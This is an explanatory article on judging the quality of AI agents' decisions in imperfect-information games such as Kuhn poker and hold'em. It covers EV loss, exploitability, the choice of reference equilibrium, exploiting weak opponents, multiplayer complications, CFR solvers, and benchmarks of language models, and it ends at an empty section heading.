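# Evaluating the quality of AI decisions in imperfect-information games

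## Why choices made with hidden information are hard to judge

In an imperfect-information game, players cannot see everything that matters to their choices. Poker and bridge players hide their cards from one another, and in the party game Werewolf, most players do not know who is on which side. Chess and backgammon are perfect-information games because both players see the whole board. Poker has been the standard example of an imperfect-information game since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devoted more than thirty pages to it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the book that laid the foundation for modern game theory. According to Schmid's *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), AI researchers then tested many algorithms only on poker.

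Judging an AI agent in an imperfect-information game means deciding whether it chose well given what it could know, which is harder than checking whether it won.

An information set is all the game situations that look the same to the player who must act. A player who holds two nines and faces a bet is in the same information set whether her opponent has aces or nothing, so she has to treat those situations alike. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action at every information set, and it is called mixed if it randomises.

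Rock-paper-scissors shows why a player might randomise. The players throw at the same time, which is equivalent to one choosing first and hiding the choice. A player who always makes the same throw loses every round to an opponent who notices. A player who makes each throw with probability one third breaks even on average against anyone. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and game theorists call such a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and plays both positions equally often cannot lose on average against any opponent. This guarantee does not extend to other games. In Schmid's example, two drivers meet at a crossroads. "You stop, I go" and "I stop, you go" are both equilibria, but the drivers crash if each follows the one in which he goes.

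### A bluff with three cards

Kuhn poker, a small poker game played with one jack, one queen and one king, is enough to show why players bluff. In a slightly simplified moment from the game, the pot holds two chips, Ben has the queen, and Anna is equally likely to have the king or the jack. Both players know that much. If Anna checks, they turn over their cards and the higher one wins the pot. If she bets one chip, Ben can call by matching it or fold and give up the pot.

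Anna's two possible hands, with their probabilities, make up her range. The expected value (EV) of an action is its average result over all hidden cards, future cards and later play. With the king, Anna should always bet, because she wins the two chips whether or not she bets, and betting wins her a third if Ben calls. With the jack, checking wins nothing, while a bluff wins two chips if Ben folds and loses one if he calls.

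Suppose Anna bluffs with a third of her jacks and Ben calls two thirds of her bets. Three quarters of Anna's bets then come from kings, so Ben's call has an EV of ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0 chips, the same as folding. Anna's bluff has an EV of ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0 chips, the same as checking the jack. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so they are at equilibrium.

### Two-player no-limit hold'em

Most of the evidence on AI agents comes from a far larger game, two-player (or heads-up) no-limit Texas hold'em. Before each hand, the players post forced bets, called the small blind and the big blind, and each receives two private cards. They then bet in four rounds, which take place before any shared cards are dealt, after the first three (the flop), after the fourth (the turn) and after the fifth (the river). A player can fold, check or call, or bet or raise any amount up to their whole stack of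 chips. The game is called "no-limit" for this reason, whereas bet sizes are fixed in limit hold'em. If nobody folds, the player with the best combination of private and shared cards wins the pot.

Anna's range covered two hands, but a hold'em range covers 1,326 two-card hands. Schmid gives about 6 × 10^161 information sets for the version of hold'em played in the annual computer poker competition.

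Researchers state win rates in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) or in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand), and 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb/hand. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, estimate that strong professionals win around 5 bb/100. Their benchmark tests agents against a strong program that approximates equilibrium play (GTO, or "game-theory optimal"). The program won about 65 bb/100 against an agent that folded whenever it could, and 16 bb/100 against OpenAI's GPT-5.3. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, give the GPT-5.3 result as 160 mbb/hand.

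### What backgammon and blackjack make possible

Chance alone does not make choices hard to judge. Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions* (2006), contrast poker with backgammon and blackjack, where choices can be judged exactly despite the luck involved. In backgammon the dice are random, but both players see the whole position. In blackjack the dealer follows fixed rules, so the player can treat the dealer's face-down card like any other unseen card. Each choice in these games therefore has an objective expected value (EV), and usually exactly one choice has the highest. A computer can find that choice in blackjack by working through the cards left in the deck. In backgammon, a strong program plays the position out many times with new dice rolls and averages the results. The size of a mistake is the EV of the best choice minus the EV of the one made, regardless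 of how the dice or cards later fell.

Chess positions can be evaluated in the same way, though chess has no dice. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments between language models and used the chess engine Stockfish to turn each position into a probability of winning. These probabilities showed that the models' chances stayed roughly level in the opening and diverged in the middle of the game.

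This method is hard to apply to poker. Billings and Kan thought the programs of their day were too weak to use for evaluating decisions, but they also saw a more basic problem that better programs do not solve.

### Luck swamps results

Ben's call with the queen is not a mistake, even though it loses three times in four. Hold'em results are noisier. Billings and Kan analyze a hand of limit hold'em in which Alfred held the ace and king of clubs and Betty held the seven and six of hearts. Alfred paired his king on the flop and bet strongly. On the turn, Betty still had nothing and paid 2 small bets (the betting unit of the early rounds) for a chance at a pot of 12. Ten of the 44 remaining cards would give her a straight or a pair. Her call was right if a pair would be enough to win, but wrong if she needed one of the four cards that made a straight, and she had no way to know which was the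 case. The river card was a four, which gave her a straight, and she won 11 small bets. Most players would agree that Alfred played well. Billings and Kan write that an expert might take Betty for a world-class player or a weak one.

Playing more hands makes it easier to tell two agents apart, but only slowly. If the difference in skill is half as large, detecting it takes about four times as many hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used 40 games per pair of models in chess but needed 20,000 hands per pair in poker, even though they dealt every sequence of cards twice with the seats swapped.

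A tempting short cut is to turn all the cards face up afterwards and ask what each player should have done. Billings and Kan had tried this, and found it unreliable. Alfred's last bet, with what any sensible player would take for the best hand, counts as an error by that standard, because he would not have made it had he seen Betty's cards. The standard asks him to act differently in situations he cannot tell apart, which no strategy can do. Bridge has a neat case of the same fault. A declarer may be able to capture a missing queen by playing through either opponent. With the cards visible this succeeds every time. At the table the declarer has to guess, and is right half the time. An analyst who scored the play with open cards would record a certain success missed through bad play, where there had only ever been a coin toss. (Billings and Kan went on to build a better tool for filtering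 out luck, DIVAT.)

### Often no single action is best

At equilibrium, Anna's jack earns nothing whether she bets or checks. The correct strategy is to bet it one time in three, a frequency nobody can observe in a single hand. According to Billings and Kan, a sound poker strategy needs some balance of bluffs and traps, but players have wide latitude in how they reach it, and radically different strategies can have the same expected value.

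*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) describes both people and language models as treating a decision as a prediction problem, in which the task is to name the one action that will turn out best. A solver, a program that computes an approximate equilibrium, instead outputs a probability for each possible action, without giving reasons.

Many actions are still clearly bad. For example, Anna gives up chips whenever she checks the king. But a critic who marks every departure from the equilibrium's most frequent action as an error will condemn good play. Accepting any action that equilibrium play ever uses is too lenient, because it would pass a player who bluffs with every jack.

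The best action also depends on the opponent. In poker, a player with a middling hand should call more often against someone who bluffs too much and fold against someone who seldom bluffs. A judgment of an action is therefore incomplete until the critic says which kind of opponent they are assuming.

### An action's value depends on hands the player does not hold

If Anna bet only her kings and Ben noticed, he would fold every time, and an occasional bluff with a jack would earn her two chips. If she also bet every jack, half her bets would be bluffs, and Ben's best response (the strategy that earns the most against one fixed opponent strategy) would be to call every time. The same bluff would then lose her one chip. The value of her king would change too, from two chips if she never bluffed to three if she always did.

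Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3, playing from the big blind against an opening bet, re-raised only its very best hands and called with almost all the rest. None of those re-raises looks wrong on its own, but the pattern lets a clever opponent infer a premium hand from a re-raise and respond accordingly.

In Schmid's formal account, a position in a perfect-information game has one value, regardless of the moves that led to it. With hidden information, a public situation has a separate value for each hand a player might hold. Those values depend on both players' ranges, which depend on how both would have played earlier with every hand. A small shift in strategy can also change them sharply. If the first player in rock-paper-scissors favours rock very slightly, the best response is always paper, so a hidden rock is worth −1 and a hidden scissors +1, although the value of the game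 as a whole has barely moved from zero.

Poker decisions are hard to judge from the record of a match, which shows only what an agent did with the cards it had. The value of a decision depends largely on what the agent would have done with cards it wasn't dealt, and on what the opponent believed it would have done with them.

### Poker programs and language models

Specialised poker programs have been superhuman at two-player no-limit hold'em since 2017. DeepStack, which Schmid helped to build, beat professional players, and so did Libratus, across 120,000 hands according to IBTimes UK's *How AI Tools Are Quietly Changing Online Poker Strategy*. These programs still do not play perfectly, however. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists two-player limit hold'em as essentially solved and the no-limit game as unsolved, so even the strongest program provides only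 an approximate standard for judging decisions.

More recent studies test general language models. Plomecka and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Kaggle, ranked 39 models, including Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, across ten games, and had results for 28 of them in two-player no-limit hold'em. Unlike the specialised programs, these models can also explain their choices in words, and researchers encourage them to do so. Provost and colleagues told each model to give its reasons. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues required a reasoning trace that used poker terms such as pot odds, the cost of a call relative to the size of the pot. Li and colleagues begin with the puzzle of why models that can explain pot odds fluently lose so heavily when they play.

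### Result, action, strategy, explanation

Suppose Anna bets the jack, Ben calls, and she loses a chip. The result is bad, but the action is sound because the bet does no worse than a check against an equilibrium opponent. Her strategy may still be poor. If she bets every jack, an opponent who always calls will keep her earnings a third of a chip per hand below what equilibrium play would earn her, and that shortfall is her exploitability. If she says she bet because Ben folds too often, she may be wrong about Ben, or she may be right about him but have bet for another reason.

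Evaluations of AI agents mostly report success, but Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) point out in *Instrumenting Failure* that success does not show whether a decision was sound or lucky. They scored three small language models at every decision in five small games, and some of their findings concern a model's whole strategy rather than any single move. In 10 of the 38 match-ups where equilibrium play varied with the situation, the model did the same thing throughout. This was partly because each model was set to always give its likeliest answer, and it became much rarer when a little randomness was allowed. They also asked the models what they believed about the opponent's hidden cards or moves, and recorded those answers separately from the actions, because an agent can act against an accurate belief or act consistently on a false one.

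A model's explanations need to be tested separately from its decisions. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) uses a language model to grade another model's written reasoning from 0, for a pure hunch, to 2, for reasoning grounded in odds and game theory. This grade measures the kind of argument the model gives, so a model can score 2 and still make a losing bet.

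## Choosing what counts as a good choice

Researchers judge an agent's choices against an opponent that plays an equilibrium strategy, the opponent that would do best against the agent, and the opponent it actually faced. A choice can look good against one of these and poor against another.

### Three opponents to measure against

An equilibrium opponent suits the scoring of single actions. The score is the EV loss, which is how much less the chosen action earns than the best one available:

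EV loss = EV(best action) − EV(chosen action)

The critic computes both values against the same opponent strategy. This requires no information about the agent's real opponents, so two agents that have never played each other can receive comparable scores.

The worst possible opponent gives a score for a whole strategy, its exploitability. Write σ for the agent's strategy, τ for the opponent's, u(σ, τ) for the agent's average winnings, and v for what the agent would win if both sides played an equilibrium. Then

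exploitability(σ) = v − (the smallest u(σ, τ) over all τ)

An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. The case for using exploitability as a standard is that it measures safety, because no opponent, however well informed, can push the agent's average winnings below v by more than this amount. Programs can compute it exactly in small games but only estimate it in large ones. Schmid also warns that exploitability leaves out a lot, since a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns.

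Ganzfried (2025) says an agent's goal is to maximise its total reward against the opponents it encounters. *CEO-Poker* (Li, 2026) treats equilibrium play and exploitation as two optimisation problems whose solutions generally differ. Equilibrium play maximises winnings against whichever opponent would hurt the agent most, while exploitation maximises them against one particular opponent. An agent can do much better by one standard than by the other. Li's hold'em agent did not beat Slumbot, a program that plays close to equilibrium, but it won much more than Slumbot did from opponents with obvious weaknesses.

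Profit is an unreliable standard, though, because it depends on the opponents. Schmid notes that agent A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A. Adding more copies of B to the pool would then raise A's ranking without any change in how A plays.

### EV mistakes and frequency mistakes

Provost and colleagues sort errors in two-player games into two types. An EV mistake is an action that equilibrium play never uses and that loses EV against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is an action that equilibrium play does use, taken too often or too rarely.

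Frequency mistakes don't lower a player's EV against an equilibrium opponent. When an equilibrium strategy mixes two actions, both must have the same EV, since otherwise the player would gain by always taking the better one. A player who gets the proportions wrong therefore loses nothing until the opponent notices and adjusts. In rock-paper-scissors, every throw has an EV of zero against an equilibrium opponent, so EV mistakes are impossible, and a player who always throws rock is making only a frequency mistake.

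A match against a fixed equilibrium program can therefore reveal EV mistakes but not frequency mistakes. Provost and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own benchmark, whose program does not adapt to its opponents. They suspect that language models are highly exploitable because the models randomise so little, but the benchmark's win rates cannot measure how exploitable they are.

### Kuhn poker in full

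Anna and Ben can now play all of Kuhn poker instead of one moment from it. Each puts in one chip, the ante, and receives one of the three cards. The betting goes as before, except that Ben can also bet one chip after Anna checks, and she then calls or folds. Counting the ante, a player who folds loses 1 chip, and the loser of a called bet loses 2.

The game has twelve information sets, six for each player. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Ben has a single equilibrium strategy, but Anna has one for every value of a bluffing probability *a* between 0 and 1/3. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) writes Anna's strategies slightly differently and states that there are no other equilibria. The table gives the probability of each bet or call.

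| Card | Anna bets first | Anna calls after checking | Ben bets after a check | Ben calls a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | a | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | a + 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| King | 3a | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Anna bets with a king three times as often as with a jack, which makes calling and folding equally good for Ben when he has a queen. The more often she bets her kings, the weaker the hands she checks are on average, so she has to call more often with a queen to stop Ben from bluffing after she checks.

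To find what the game is worth, take Anna's cards one at a time against Ben's equilibrium strategy.

When she has the jack, checking loses the ante whichever card Ben has, so it is worth −1. If she bets and Ben has the king, he calls and she loses 2. If he has the queen, he calls a third of the time, so her average result is 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 1 = 0. Ben is equally likely to have the king or the queen, so betting is also worth −1.

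Suppose she has the queen, checks, and calls any bet. If Ben has the jack, he bluffs a third of the time, so she averages 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3. If he has the king, she loses 2. Her overall average is −1/3, the same as if she checks and folds to any bet. If she bets the queen, she wins 1 against the jack, because Ben folds it, and loses 2 against the king, for an average of −1/2.

With the king, checking earns 4/3 against the jack and 1 against the queen, or 7/6 on average. Betting earns 1 against the jack and 4/3 against the queen, which also averages 7/6.

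Anna receives each card a third of the time, so the game is worth (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) / 3 = −1/18 of a chip to her and +1/18 to Ben. Betting earns her the same as checking when she holds the jack, and also when she holds the king, which allows many equilibria. Betting the queen is an EV mistake that costs her 1/6 of a chip each time.

### Two errors, and the opponents who punish them

Suppose Ben plays his equilibrium strategy except that he never calls a bet with the queen, so his only error is how often he calls with that card. This does not lower his expected winnings against any of Anna's equilibrium strategies, because calling and folding are both worth −1 to his queen when she bets. If a = 0, she never bets first, so he never faces this choice.

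Anna can exploit Ben's errors by changing her strategy. The next table shows her average winnings with each card. The value of a check stays the same throughout because neither of Ben's errors affects how he plays after a check.

| Anna's card | Check | Bet, Ben at equilibrium | Bet, Ben never calls with the queen | Bet, Ben always folds the king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
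| Queen | −1/3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |
| King | 7/6 | 7/6 | 1 | 7/6 |

If Ben never calls with the queen, Anna's best response is to bet every jack and check everything else. With the jack, she now wins 1 chip when he holds the queen and loses 2 when he holds the king, an average of −1/2. She averages −1/3 with the queen and 7/6 with the king, so her overall average is (−1/2 − 1/3 + 7/6) / 3 = 1/9 of a chip per hand. Her average was −1/18 before, so she gains 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6 of a chip per hand, and Ben's exploitability is 1/6.

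Now suppose that Ben calls correctly with the queen but always folds the king to a bet, even though the king cannot lose. Against the equilibrium with a = 1/3, this is a much worse blunder. Ben has the king and Anna the jack in one deal out of six, and she bets that jack a third of the time, so he faces the decision in 1/18 of all hands. Folding loses 1 chip where calling would win 2, so the EV loss is 3 chips each time, or 3 × 1/18 = 1/6 of a chip per hand.

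Against the equilibrium with a = 0, the same blunder loses Ben nothing, because Anna never bets first and so he never gets the chance to fold. For other values of a, it loses him a/2 per hand.

Anna's best response to Ben folding the king is to bet every jack and queen. The value of the game to her is then (1/2 + 1 + 7/6) / 3 = 8/9, which makes Ben's exploitability 8/9 + 1/18 = 17/18, nearly a full chip per hand.

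| Ben's error | Cost when a = 0 | Cost when a = 1/3 | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never calls with the queen | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Always folds the king | 0 | 1/6 | 17/18 |

Refusing to call with the queen might even be correct against a real opponent. If Anna bets every king and never bluffs, calling with the queen always loses Ben an extra chip. By never calling with it, he earns 1/18 of a chip per hand more than he would with his equilibrium strategy.

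*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) reports a similar gap for the nit, a scripted Kuhn poker player that bets and calls only with the king. Averaged over both seats, the nit loses nothing to an equilibrium opponent but loses 0.25 chips a hand to a best response. A benchmark that used only the equilibrium opponent would give the nit a perfect score.

### Which equilibrium does the judging

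In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria give a player the same guarantee. Judging an opponent's errors against different equilibria can still give different results, as the folded king shows. Equilibrium strategies also win different amounts against weak players. Against someone who never bets or calls, Anna's equilibrium strategy wins 2a/3 of a chip per hand, which is nothing at a = 0 and 2/9 at a = 1/3. A best response bets every hand and wins 1. Murgoci and colleagues say they set a to 1/3, but the 0.067 they report for this match-up fits a = 0.1. Researchers need accurate details like this to reproduce a score.

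Evaluators usually take whichever equilibrium their solver reaches instead of choosing one deliberately. In the *Survey*'s Kuhn experiment, the average strategies of two solving algorithms shifted along Anna's family of equilibria as the algorithms ran.

Measuring how far an agent's action probabilities are from one equilibrium is even riskier. If the reference is a = 1/3, Anna always bets the king. An agent that always checks it, as at a = 0, loses nothing but is as far from the reference as possible at that decision. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own scores, which compare models with a single computed equilibrium. Such a distance does not account for other equilibria, penalises actions of equal value and does not reward exploiting a weak opponent, so they interpret it as deviation from a reference, not as lost value.

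They also have a partial remedy for situations that the reference strategy never reaches, which is to mix in a small amount of random play so that every situation comes up occasionally. If a = 0 is modified this way, Anna sometimes bets by accident, and folding the king costs Ben 3 chips whenever she does. His average loss per hand is still tiny, but a critic who looks at the decision itself can see the blunder. In this case, it's even simpler to show that folding is a mistake without using an equilibrium, because the king beats both of the cards Anna could have.

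*Skill Issue* (2026), which tested small language models on Kuhn poker in several languages, treats folding the king to a bet as a severe strategic error. Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it did so at most 2.0% of the time in any language. The study also credits this model with responding consistently to its cards, because in every language it bet more often with a higher card. This is a poor test of play, because an equilibrium player sometimes bets the jack but never bets the queen. At equilibrium, betting the queen never earns more than checking it from either seat, and usually earns less. Gemma bet the queen between 41.6% of the time, in Malay, and 63.3%, in Hebrew.

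### Leaving equilibrium to exploit a weak opponent

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define what equilibrium play gives up against a fixed opponent τ:

forgone gain ≤ (the largest u(σ, τ) over all σ) − v

The right-hand side is what a best response earns beyond the value of the game. Equilibrium play may earn some of this when the opponent makes EV mistakes, but it earns nothing from frequency mistakes. If Ben never calls with the queen, Anna earns none of the extra 1/6 of a chip unless she leaves equilibrium.

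Exploiting an opponent usually makes a player exploitable. If Anna bets every jack and checks every king, and Ben works this out, he will call every bet with the queen. Each jack then costs her 2 chips instead of 1, which leaves her 1/3 of a chip per hand worse off than at equilibrium. If she is right about Ben, she gains 1/6 instead, so the plan is worthwhile only if she is more than two-thirds sure that she is right. A critic who doesn't know what evidence she has about Ben cannot tell whether her bluffs are mistakes.

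Exploitation can bring large gains in experiments. Murgoci and colleagues trained an agent that remembers earlier hands against the same opponent. It won an average of 0.38 chips a hand from the seven scripted Kuhn poker players it had trained against, where equilibrium play won 0.08 and best responses would have won about 0.41. Against seven players it had not met before, it won 0.10 of a possible 0.20 or so. Nearly all of these opponents followed a fixed strategy and none adjusted to the agent, so the experiment tested the rewards of exploitation more than its dangers.

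Li and Huang also measured the dangers in Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards and two betting rounds. Some of their opponents strayed only slightly from equilibrium, but did so at many decisions. Against one of them, an agent that immediately played a best response to its estimate of the opponent's strategy lost 0.66 chips a hand. The estimate was reliable for parts of the strategy, but the agent had seen too little of it to know the rest.

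The agent can do better by hedging, preparing for an opponent who follows the estimated strategy with weight p and otherwise plays as well as possible. Setting p = 0 produces equilibrium play, and p = 1 produces a best response to the estimate. Against one strongly deviating opponent, p = 0.5 achieved 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. Li and Huang's agent also computes the exploitability of each new strategy before playing it and rejects any that exceeds a preset limit. This limits how much the agent can lose if its estimate of the opponent is wrong.

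This suggests that a fair way to judge an agent that leaves equilibrium on purpose is to measure both how much it gained from the opponents it faced and how much it risked to do so. Calculating the risk exactly is feasible in Leduc but not in full no-limit hold'em.

### Three or more players

An equilibrium strategy is safe in a two-player game where each player loses only what the other gains. If Anna and Ben are at equilibrium, Ben cannot gain by changing his strategy, so no change he makes can hurt Anna. With a third player, Ben's change may hurt Anna even if he gains nothing, because the chips she loses can go to the third player.

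Li and Huang (2026) give a small example in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, retold here with names. Anna either does nothing or makes a move that gives Cleo one chip. At the same time, Ben either stays or steps aside. If Anna moves, the chip comes from Ben if he stays and from Anna if he steps aside. If she does nothing, nobody wins or loses. "Anna does nothing, Ben stays" is an equilibrium because neither of them can gain by changing alone. But Anna can also move without losing anything, and Ben then loses a chip even though he is playing his equilibrium strategy.

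Players can also coordinate against an opponent. *Game-theoretic analysis of Guts Poker* (2021) studies a game in which each player decides whether to stay in or drop out. It has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy and breaks even on average. With three or more players, all but one of them can profit by changing strategy together, at the expense of the player who keeps the equilibrium strategy.

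Choosing among several equilibria also becomes a problem. With two players, Anna can use any strategy from her family, whichever equilibrium Ben has in mind. With more, players who each follow a different equilibrium may end up in no equilibrium, like Schmid's two drivers at the crossroads. Requiring the payoffs to add up to zero does not remove the problem. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) points out that any two-player game can become a three-player game whose payoffs add up to zero if a dummy player, who never acts, absorbs the difference. *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) finds three separate equilibria at some pot sizes, and suggests that equilibrium play may matter less in games with more than two players than professionals believe.

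Equilibrium methods can still produce strong players. Pluribus reached a superhuman level in six-player hold'em by refining a precomputed strategy during play, though its refinements had no safety guarantee. Li and Huang tested similar refinements in small three-player games and measured the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone. Unchecked refinements increased this maximum gain by more than a small tolerance in 80% of cases in Kuhn poker and 12% in Leduc.

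In games with more than two players, a critic can still compute EV loss by fixing a strategy for every other player. An EV loss of zero then means the agent could not have done better against those strategies. Unlike in the two-player game, the agent can still lose money when the others depart from equilibrium, even if it scores zero at every decision against equilibrium opponents and mixes its actions in exactly the equilibrium proportions.

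## Computing a reference answer with a solver

A critic can work out EVs for Kuhn poker on paper, but needs a solver for hold'em. Most solvers are based on counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). CFR runs two simulated players against each other for many rounds, starting from random play. After each round, it moves both players towards the actions that would have earned more.

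### Regret

The regret for an action is how much more it would have earned than the action the player took. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives the example of a player who stakes a dollar on rock-paper-scissors, throws rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. Under regret matching, the player then chooses the next throw with probability proportional to its positive regret, so they throw paper with probability 1/3, scissors with probability 2/3, and never rock.

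Suppose the player throws scissors next and loses to rock. That adds 1 to the regret for rock and 2 to the regret for paper. The totals are now 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. If no action has a positive total, the player chooses among them evenly.

Poker hands involve several decisions, so CFR keeps a total for every action at every information set. After each round it adds this amount to the total for action *a*:

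(probability that chance and the opponent lead to this situation) × (EV of *a* − EV of the current strategy)

The first factor leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if she had been trying to reach the situation, which is why the name includes "counterfactual". Leaving them out lets a player keep improving her play in situations she currently avoids.

### Ten rounds by hand

In one Kuhn poker position, the pot holds two chips, Ben has the queen, and Anna is equally likely to have the king or the jack. Anna can check or bet one chip. Both players start by choosing at random.

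When Anna has the jack, a bet has an EV of ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½. A check earns nothing, and her half-and-half mix earns ¼, so her regret is ¼ for betting and −¼ for checking. She receives the jack half the time, so CFR adds ⅛ and −⅛ to the totals. With the king, a bet has an EV of 2½ and a check has an EV of 2, so the regrets are the same.

When Ben faces a bet, Anna is equally likely to have either card. Calling has an EV of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1, folding earns nothing, and his current mix of the two earns ½. His regrets are therefore ½ for calling and −½ for folding. Anna bets half the time, so CFR halves these values and adds ¼ to his total regret for calling and −¼ to his total for folding.

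Only betting and calling now have positive totals, so in the second round Anna always bets and Ben always calls. Each bluff loses one chip more than a check would. Half of that regret is added to the total for checking the jack, which rises from −⅛ to ⅜, while the total for betting the jack stays at ⅛. In the third round Anna therefore bets the jack with probability ⅛ ÷ (⅛ + ⅜) = ¼.

| Round | Anna bets the king | Anna bets the jack | Ben calls |
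|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| 4 to 6 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 8 and 9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 57% | 0% |
| Average of all ten | 95% | 23% | 59% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 33% | 67% |

The players' strategies cycle. Anna stops bluffing because Ben always calls, Ben then stops calling, and bluffing becomes profitable again. Their average strategies, however, are already fairly close to equilibrium. In round ten Ben always folds, which is exploitable for two thirds of a chip per hand, but his average strategy is exploitable for only 0.08 of a chip. According to Neller and Lanctot, the most misunderstood fact about CFR is that the average strategy, but not necessarily the final one, approaches equilibrium.

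Gambit's *Stripped-down poker*, a tutorial for a game theory program, provides an exact check. Its game has slightly different rules but the same equilibrium.

### Why the average approaches equilibrium

Suppose that, over all the rounds, neither player could have earned more than ε extra per round by sticking to any one strategy. Any strategy Anna plays against Ben's average strategy earns her the same as its average result against each of the strategies he used. No strategy can therefore earn her more than ε per round above what she actually earned when she plays against his average. The same holds for Ben against her average. Because every chip Anna wins is one that Ben loses, neither player can gain more than the sum of these two limits, 2ε per round, by switching away from their average strategy while the other keeps theirs.

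Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at her information sets. CFR can therefore minimize regret at each information set separately. The guaranteed error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

A later version, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero, updates the players alternately and gives later rounds more weight in the average. It is often much faster than the theory guarantees, and Schmid writes that no one really knows why.

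### Setting up one poker situation

Evaluators usually solve a single situation instead of all of no-limit hold'em. *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table* (backnotprop, 2026) tested a decision model called Jev and used the free program TexasSolver on one flop, the queen of spades, nine of diamonds and four of spades. Both players had started with 100 big blinds, and one had called the other's opening raise. The solver took eight minutes and used 7.6 GB of memory to compute a strategy for every hand either player could hold, on every turn card.

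The evaluator has to describe the game before running a solver. PioSOLVER's *UPI (Universal Poker Interface) documentation* (2015) lists the shared cards, the pot, a weight for each hand in each player's range, the permitted sequences of bets, and the accuracy at which to stop. XeoPoker's *Building a tree*, the guide to another solver, also lists the players' stacks, the rake (the percentage of each pot that the house keeps) and its cap.

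Each of these settings can change the answer, as it does even in Anna and Ben's small game:

| Setting | Anna bets the jack | Ben calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 33% | 67% |
| **Stacks:** four chips each, and Anna can only check or go all-in | 67% | 33% |
| **Ranges:** Anna has the king four times in five | 100% | 0% |
| **Bet size:** two chips instead of one | 50% | 50% |
| **Rake:** the house takes 10% of every pot | 38% | 64% |
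| **Stopping point:** after ten rounds of CFR | 23% | 59% |

The starting ranges are the hardest setting to justify, because nobody can observe them. If Anna has the king four times in five, Ben should fold every time, even if she bluffs with all her jacks. A critic who assumed the two cards were equally likely would tell him to call two times in three, which would lose him 0.13 chips a hand.

Rake makes marginal calls less profitable. It also means the players' winnings no longer add up to zero, so the proof that CFR approaches equilibrium does not apply. XeoPoker warns that any rake slows its solver considerably. A benchmark without rake and a solution computed with rake describe different games, so a play that loses a little EV in one may be correct in the other.

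### What comes out, and how to check it

A solver outputs the frequency of each action for every hand, along with the hand's EV. In backnotprop's solution, a player with the jack and ten of spades faces a bet of 8 big blinds into a pot of 10.5 on the turn. The solver calls 96% of the time and raises to 24 the other 4%, so it never folds. An evaluator can't tell from these frequencies whether folding would lose a hundredth of a big blind or several big blinds, and needs the EVs to find out.

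To check a solution, the solver computes a best response for each player and measures how much that response gains. PioSOLVER reports the result as "exploitable for", and the evaluator can set the stopping accuracy in chips or as a fraction of the pot. In *Why is exploitability in percent and what is it in regard to?*, GitHub user snickerton asked what one solver's percentages referred to. The person who replied said they were percentages of the pot at the start of the solved situation, and thought other solvers did the same.

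The exploitability of backnotprop's solution was 0.59%. If TexasSolver reports exploitability as a percentage of the pot, this is about 0.04 big blinds, since the pot on the flop was 6.5 big blinds. This figure is an average over every hand and every line of play, so a line that comes up once in a hundred times could contain an error of nearly 4 big blinds without raising the average above 0.04. A critic evaluating one decision should therefore also check the part of the solution that follows it. PioSOLVER can compute the exploitability from any point and continue solving from there.

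### How accurately researchers have solved whole games

Two-player limit hold'em is the largest poker game with a solution of known accuracy. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, an extended version of their 2015 paper) calls it "essentially weakly solved". A game is weakly solved once someone has a strategy that secures its full value from the starting position. "Essentially" allows for an error too small to notice in a lifetime of play. A person who played the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands, and luck would still hide an edge of 1 mbb/hand. Bowling and colleagues therefore set the threshold at 1 mbb/hand, and their strategy's exploitability is below that.

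The game has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, or 1.38 × 10^13 after merging those that differ only by symmetries such as swapping suits. CFR+ ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68 days. Compression reduced the storage needed for the strategy and regrets from 262 terabytes to less than 11.

No-limit hold'em is too large for anyone to store a strategy for the whole game, let alone compute that strategy's exact exploitability, so every solution depends on some simplification.

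### Grouped hands and missing bets

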